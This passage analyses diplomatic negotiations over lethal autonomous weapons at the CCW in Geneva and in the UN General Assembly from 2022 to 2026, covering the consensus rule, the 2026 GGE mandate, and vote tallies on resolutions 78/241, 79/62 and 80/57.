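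The word-by-word sequence comes from his account, but other reports support its outline. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes a Russian objection to the agenda on the first day and negotiators emerging at 4.30 a.m. on Saturday with a compromise. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian's report that the all-night session did not overcome Russian objections. The final document does not name the states that objected, but according to 日本時事新聞 it records that the parties failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure.

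Løvold himself points out that even the 2 a.m. text was no longer a mandate for a treaty. The majority had given up the commitment to a protocol during the night to win over both Russia and the United States. Russia's last objections led to the removal of a verb and a reference to prohibitions. These changes mattered politically, but the text had already left open whether the result would be legally binding.

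The adopted mandate requires the GGE to write an instrument setting out which principles and requirements of IHL apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must make that recommendation by consensus.

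Officials and campaigners described the decision differently. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, welcomed a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The decision is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the group will now draft the instrument itself and not just its elements, but it is a defeat when measured against what nearly 100 governments had asked for.

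### The rule or the opponents?

The consensus rule explains why the CCW did not start treaty negotiations in 2026. If the campaign's count is right and nearly all those states are parties, more than three-quarters of the membership wanted a binding instrument, enough to win under any ordinary voting rule. The rule also gives a single government great power over procedure. Russia held up the agenda in March 2022 and again in November 2026 without needing allies.

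The consensus rule did not change between May 2023 and September 2026, so it cannot explain why the group agreed on so much more in 2026. That year states adopted a description of the weapons, a clause on deactivation and measures against bias, all of which the same rule had kept out in 2023. The CCW also adopted its ban on blinding lasers by consensus in 1995. Outcomes depend on what the main military powers will accept, and in 2026 they accepted more detail about existing law but no commitment to new law.

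Two American votes show that Russia was not the only obstacle. In 2023 the United States neither opposed resolution 78/241 nor abstained. In October 2026 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus in voting against a First Committee draft that called on the CCW parties to move to negotiations. The later text went further, so the two votes do not prove that the American position hardened. But even if Russia had accepted the word "negotiate", the parties would still have needed American agreement to a binding result.

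Human Rights Watch was right that a determined majority could not get a treaty out of the CCW, and the record since 2022 has supported its prediction that the forum would produce voluntary commitments at best. Its claim that consensus was the main reason for the failure is less convincing, because the rule only matters when a state is determined to use it. A forum that votes would let the majority write a treaty without Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to join, and the majority would have to decide whether a treaty without them was worth having.

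## How did the dispute reach the General Assembly, and what did resolution 78/241 do?

Governments had begun to raise autonomous weapons in the General Assembly before the GGE met in 2023. In October 2022 Austria led a joint statement by 70 states in the Assembly's First Committee. The statement was not binding, but it showed that a large group of states would take a position on the subject in New York. *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, describes the Assembly's 2023 resolution, its first on these weapons, as building on that statement.

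### From regional conferences to a draft resolution

Several governments organised meetings outside the CCW in 2023. The preamble to resolution 78/241, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), gives their dates. The Netherlands and South Korea held a summit on 15 and 16 February. A week later, Costa Rica hosted the regional conference that produced the Belén Communiqué. Luxembourg held a conference on 25 and 26 April, three weeks before the GGE reconvened. Trinidad and Tobago hosted another on 5 and 6 September, where the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued a declaration supporting a treaty.

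The May session and the campaigners' calls to leave the CCW came between the last two conferences. The campaigners already had the General Assembly in mind as an alternative, with the nuclear ban treaty as a precedent.

On 5 October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric jointly urged world leaders to negotiate a treaty by 2026 with clear prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons. They argued that "setting clear international red lines will benefit all States", according to Computer Weekly. The appeal gave supporters of a treaty a deadline and the backing of two prominent institutions, though neither institution can start negotiations.

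Austria introduced its draft resolution, L.56, that same month. Stop Killer Robots lists 43 sponsors, including Austria, Germany, Mexico, the Philippines, and the countries that hosted the three conferences and the Dutch summit. None of the Security Council's five permanent members sponsored it, and neither did Brazil, which had chaired the GGE. The sponsors consulted other governments in Geneva and New York and amended the text to emphasise the CCW's role.

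### What the Assembly decided

The resolution has four operative paragraphs, which are the ones that request or decide something. The First Committee voted on each separately on 1 November, according to the official record, *First Committee 28th meeting* (UN General Assembly, 2023). The votes below are listed as for, against and abstaining.

| Paragraph | Content | Vote | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
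| 1 | Stresses the urgent need to address the challenges of autonomous weapons, "in particular through" the GGE | 154–0–12 | None |
| 2 | Asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on them in 2024 | 150–0–16 | None |
| 3 | Asks him to invite views from the ICRC, other international organisations, civil society, scientists and industry | 152–3–9 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |
| 4 | Puts LAWS on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2024 | 154–3–9 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |

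The first paragraph referred states back to Geneva, although the words "in particular" left room for other forums. The second asked for views on the role of humans in the use of force and on humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns. The third gave campaigners and the ICRC a formal way to contribute, less than six months after Russia asked to have them removed from the last night of the GGE.

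The Assembly did not tell anyone to negotiate, and it set no rule for those who build or use these weapons. The resolution does not mention a treaty, the 2026 deadline or the GGE's May report. The Assembly welcomed the GGE's "ongoing and valuable work" and underlined "the significant progress made", without criticising the CCW. Stop Killer Robots conceded that the resolution "does not go far enough to call for negotiations".

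The preamble covers more than the GGE did in May. The Assembly affirmed there that international human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, and expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to non-state groups. Human Rights Watch had complained that the Geneva talks neglected these subjects. The Assembly also recognised that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians" in some circumstances, which is close to the American argument.

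No single country could block the draft in the Assembly, and states outside the CCW could take part, which Indonesia gave as a reason for supporting the resolution. A resolution of this kind can only recommend action to governments, so paragraph 1 urged states to act without binding them. But the Assembly can instruct the Secretary-General and set its own agenda, so paragraphs 2 to 4 took effect whether or not Russia agreed.

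### Who voted for it?

The First Committee approved the whole draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The vote in favour was lower than in November, mostly because of attendance. The roll call shows that thirteen states that had supported the draft in November did not vote in December (UN General Assembly, 2023). Three of them, the Bahamas, Belize and Sierra Leone, had sponsored it, so they had probably not changed their minds. Madagascar and South Sudan moved from support to abstention, and Niger moved from opposition to abstention. Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles newly voted in favour. Of the UN's 193 members, 26 did not vote.

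Stop Killer Robots took the November result as evidence that many states wanted progress towards new international law. Many supporters wanted less than that, as their explanations in the committee's record show. The United States and Australia voted in favour but said that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument. South Korea, another supporter, warned against "an arbitrary deadline". Poland approved of the text because it tied the subject to the GGE.

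The sponsors could have passed a stronger resolution, such as one calling for negotiations, with far fewer votes, but the United States and its allies would have been less likely to support it. Wide support made the resolution harder to dismiss as the work of a faction. To get that support, the sponsors settled for a text that asked very little of governments, even though no country had a veto in the General Assembly.

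### Objections to the text

Russia, India, China, Israel and Türkiye all argued that the subject belonged in the CCW. The other objections concerned what the resolution covered and how it described the dangers.

Iran complained that the draft did not clearly define lethal autonomous weapons. China and Israel objected that the title refers to "lethal autonomous weapons systems" but much of the text omits the word "lethal". China argued that the two terms describe different concepts and that confusing them would make consensus harder. Israel said that dropping lethality would broaden the debate and slow it down. For instance, a system that attacks only equipment might count as autonomous but not lethal. The ICRC's working description does not require lethality.

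The ICRC had made a similar complaint about the GGE's report. The lack of an agreed definition matters less here, because governments can send their views to the Secretary-General without one and can propose one in their submissions.

**Human rights.** Iran said it supported human rights in principle but did not think they belonged in a First Committee text. It objected to the preamble's mention of a Human Rights Council resolution on military technology, which the council had adopted by consensus and the Assembly only noted. Russia complained of an "undue focus" on human rights and ethics. Belarus, India, Mali, North Korea and Russia voted to delete the reference to the council's resolution.

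India abstained on all four operative paragraphs but voted against the resolution as a whole. It said the text relied on concepts that states had not agreed on, such as regional stability, and cast the only vote against the preambular paragraph on stability and an arms race. It also considered parallel processes a waste of effort and resources. Russia called the draft one-sided, saying it stressed dangers and ignored evidence that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. That criticism is fair for most of the preamble, but Russia overlooked the passage on protecting civilians.

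Iran also opposed the paragraph acknowledging the year's conferences, because it mentioned an event that had deliberately excluded some UN members. Iran did not name the event.

South Africa voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph requesting a report. It expected the report to be expensive and said that CCW parties had already made their views clear. Congo, Lesotho and Namibia also supported the resolution but abstained on that paragraph.

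China abstained, but said it supported negotiating a treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", once states had agreed on matters such as the weapons' characteristics. In May, however, China had objected to the Chair's attempt to describe the weapons. Its condition postpones a treaty for as long as states cannot agree on a description.

### Did the 2023 report cause the move?

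Campaigners declared after the May session that the CCW had failed, and five months later Austria took the subject to the General Assembly in New York. This timing suggests that the resolution was a response to the May report, but doesn't prove it. Some governments were frustrated with the GGE. Egypt told the First Committee that progress there was "quite minimal" and blamed states that believed they could keep their dominance in these technologies.

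The main elements of the move to the General Assembly were already in place before the report was adopted in May 2023. Austria had called for urgent negotiations in 2021 and led the joint statement in the First Committee in 2022. The Costa Rica and Luxembourg conferences also took place before the report was adopted. The record of the November vote contains little direct criticism of the report, and several governments praised the group's work. Japan called it "meaningful" that states had agreed on the prohibition, whose wording critics called a tautology. Brazil said it was "no small achievement" to have agreed by consensus on a framework of prohibitions and regulations.

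The report therefore probably affected the resolution's timing and the strength of its support more than the decision to approach the Assembly. If the GGE had recommended treaty negotiations in May, Austria would have had much less reason to introduce a draft that autumn. The report may also have made the resolution milder. Because the group had agreed on something, defenders of the CCW could say it was working, and the sponsors accepted a text that praised its progress.

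The First Committee's vote in New York may in turn have influenced the GGE in Geneva. The group's new mandate followed soon after the vote, and several governments had linked the two in advance. In a single statement to the committee, the United States opposed a parallel process and said it hoped for "a strong mandate" from the November meeting. Australia took the same position. Russia had just called the GGE "the only and best forum" for the subject, so letting the group's mandate lapse two weeks later would have been awkward for it.

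This is reasonable evidence that the vote gave states more to lose from a failure in Geneva, but weaker evidence that it changed the wording of the mandate. The United States said it had supported earlier mandates that let the group consider every proposal, and Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that the parties still did not authorise negotiations.

### The Assembly route after 2023

Resolution 78/241 led to further action in New York. The Secretary-General published his report in 2024, with the submissions of governments and other organisations. Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that many of them expressed frustration at the GGE's lack of progress after years of talks. Others, including the United States, defended the CCW or existing law.

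The Assembly's First Committee voted on a second resolution on 5 November 2024, and the full Assembly passed it as resolution 79/62 that December. The resolution set up talks in New York, which Human Rights Watch (2024) called a new forum for discussing the weapons under UN auspices. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) emphasised that these talks would be the first to include all states.

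| Year | First Committee | General Assembly | Main new step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Report on the views of states and others |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Call for CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument |

Ninety-six countries attended the consultations in May 2025. The consultations were informal, so they could broaden the discussion but not produce a treaty text. Stop Killer Robots urged states to meet again in New York and pass a more ambitious resolution that would set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

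In the next resolution, 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly called on CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The operative paragraphs of the 2023 resolution had not mentioned negotiations. But the Assembly did not schedule another round of consultations in New York, and only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges".

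The third resolution relied more heavily on the CCW than the first had. In the preamble, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty with prohibitions and regulations, and his remark that the work in Geneva was "moving in the right direction". Although the issue had moved to a forum without a veto, the prohibition was no more specific than the one critics had called a tautology in 2023. In nearly the same words, the Assembly reaffirmed that any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with IHL "must not be used".

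Support remained large in 2025. The First Committee approved that year's draft on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly voting record, 2025). Brazil had voted for the 2023 resolution without sponsoring it, but it was among the 21 countries that submitted the 2025 draft, which was also titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

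The United States, by contrast, voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2025 one. The new reference to negotiations may explain part of the change, since the United States had said in 2023 that it was too early for them. But Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) describes two more First Committee drafts that the United States and Russia opposed that autumn, one on military AI in general and the other on AI in nuclear weapons command systems. This suggests a broader change in American policy, not just an objection to the wording on autonomous weapons.

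The campaign had given up on the CCW in May 2023, but by 2026 it was using the Assembly mainly to put pressure on the CCW. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) advised governments to use the First Committee to declare their intention to begin negotiations urgently, and then to support a mandate for a CCW protocol at the Review Conference in November.

That October, the First Committee voted on a draft that called for a move to negotiations. The United States again voted against it. The campaign Stop Killer Robots reported that 163 states supported it (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).
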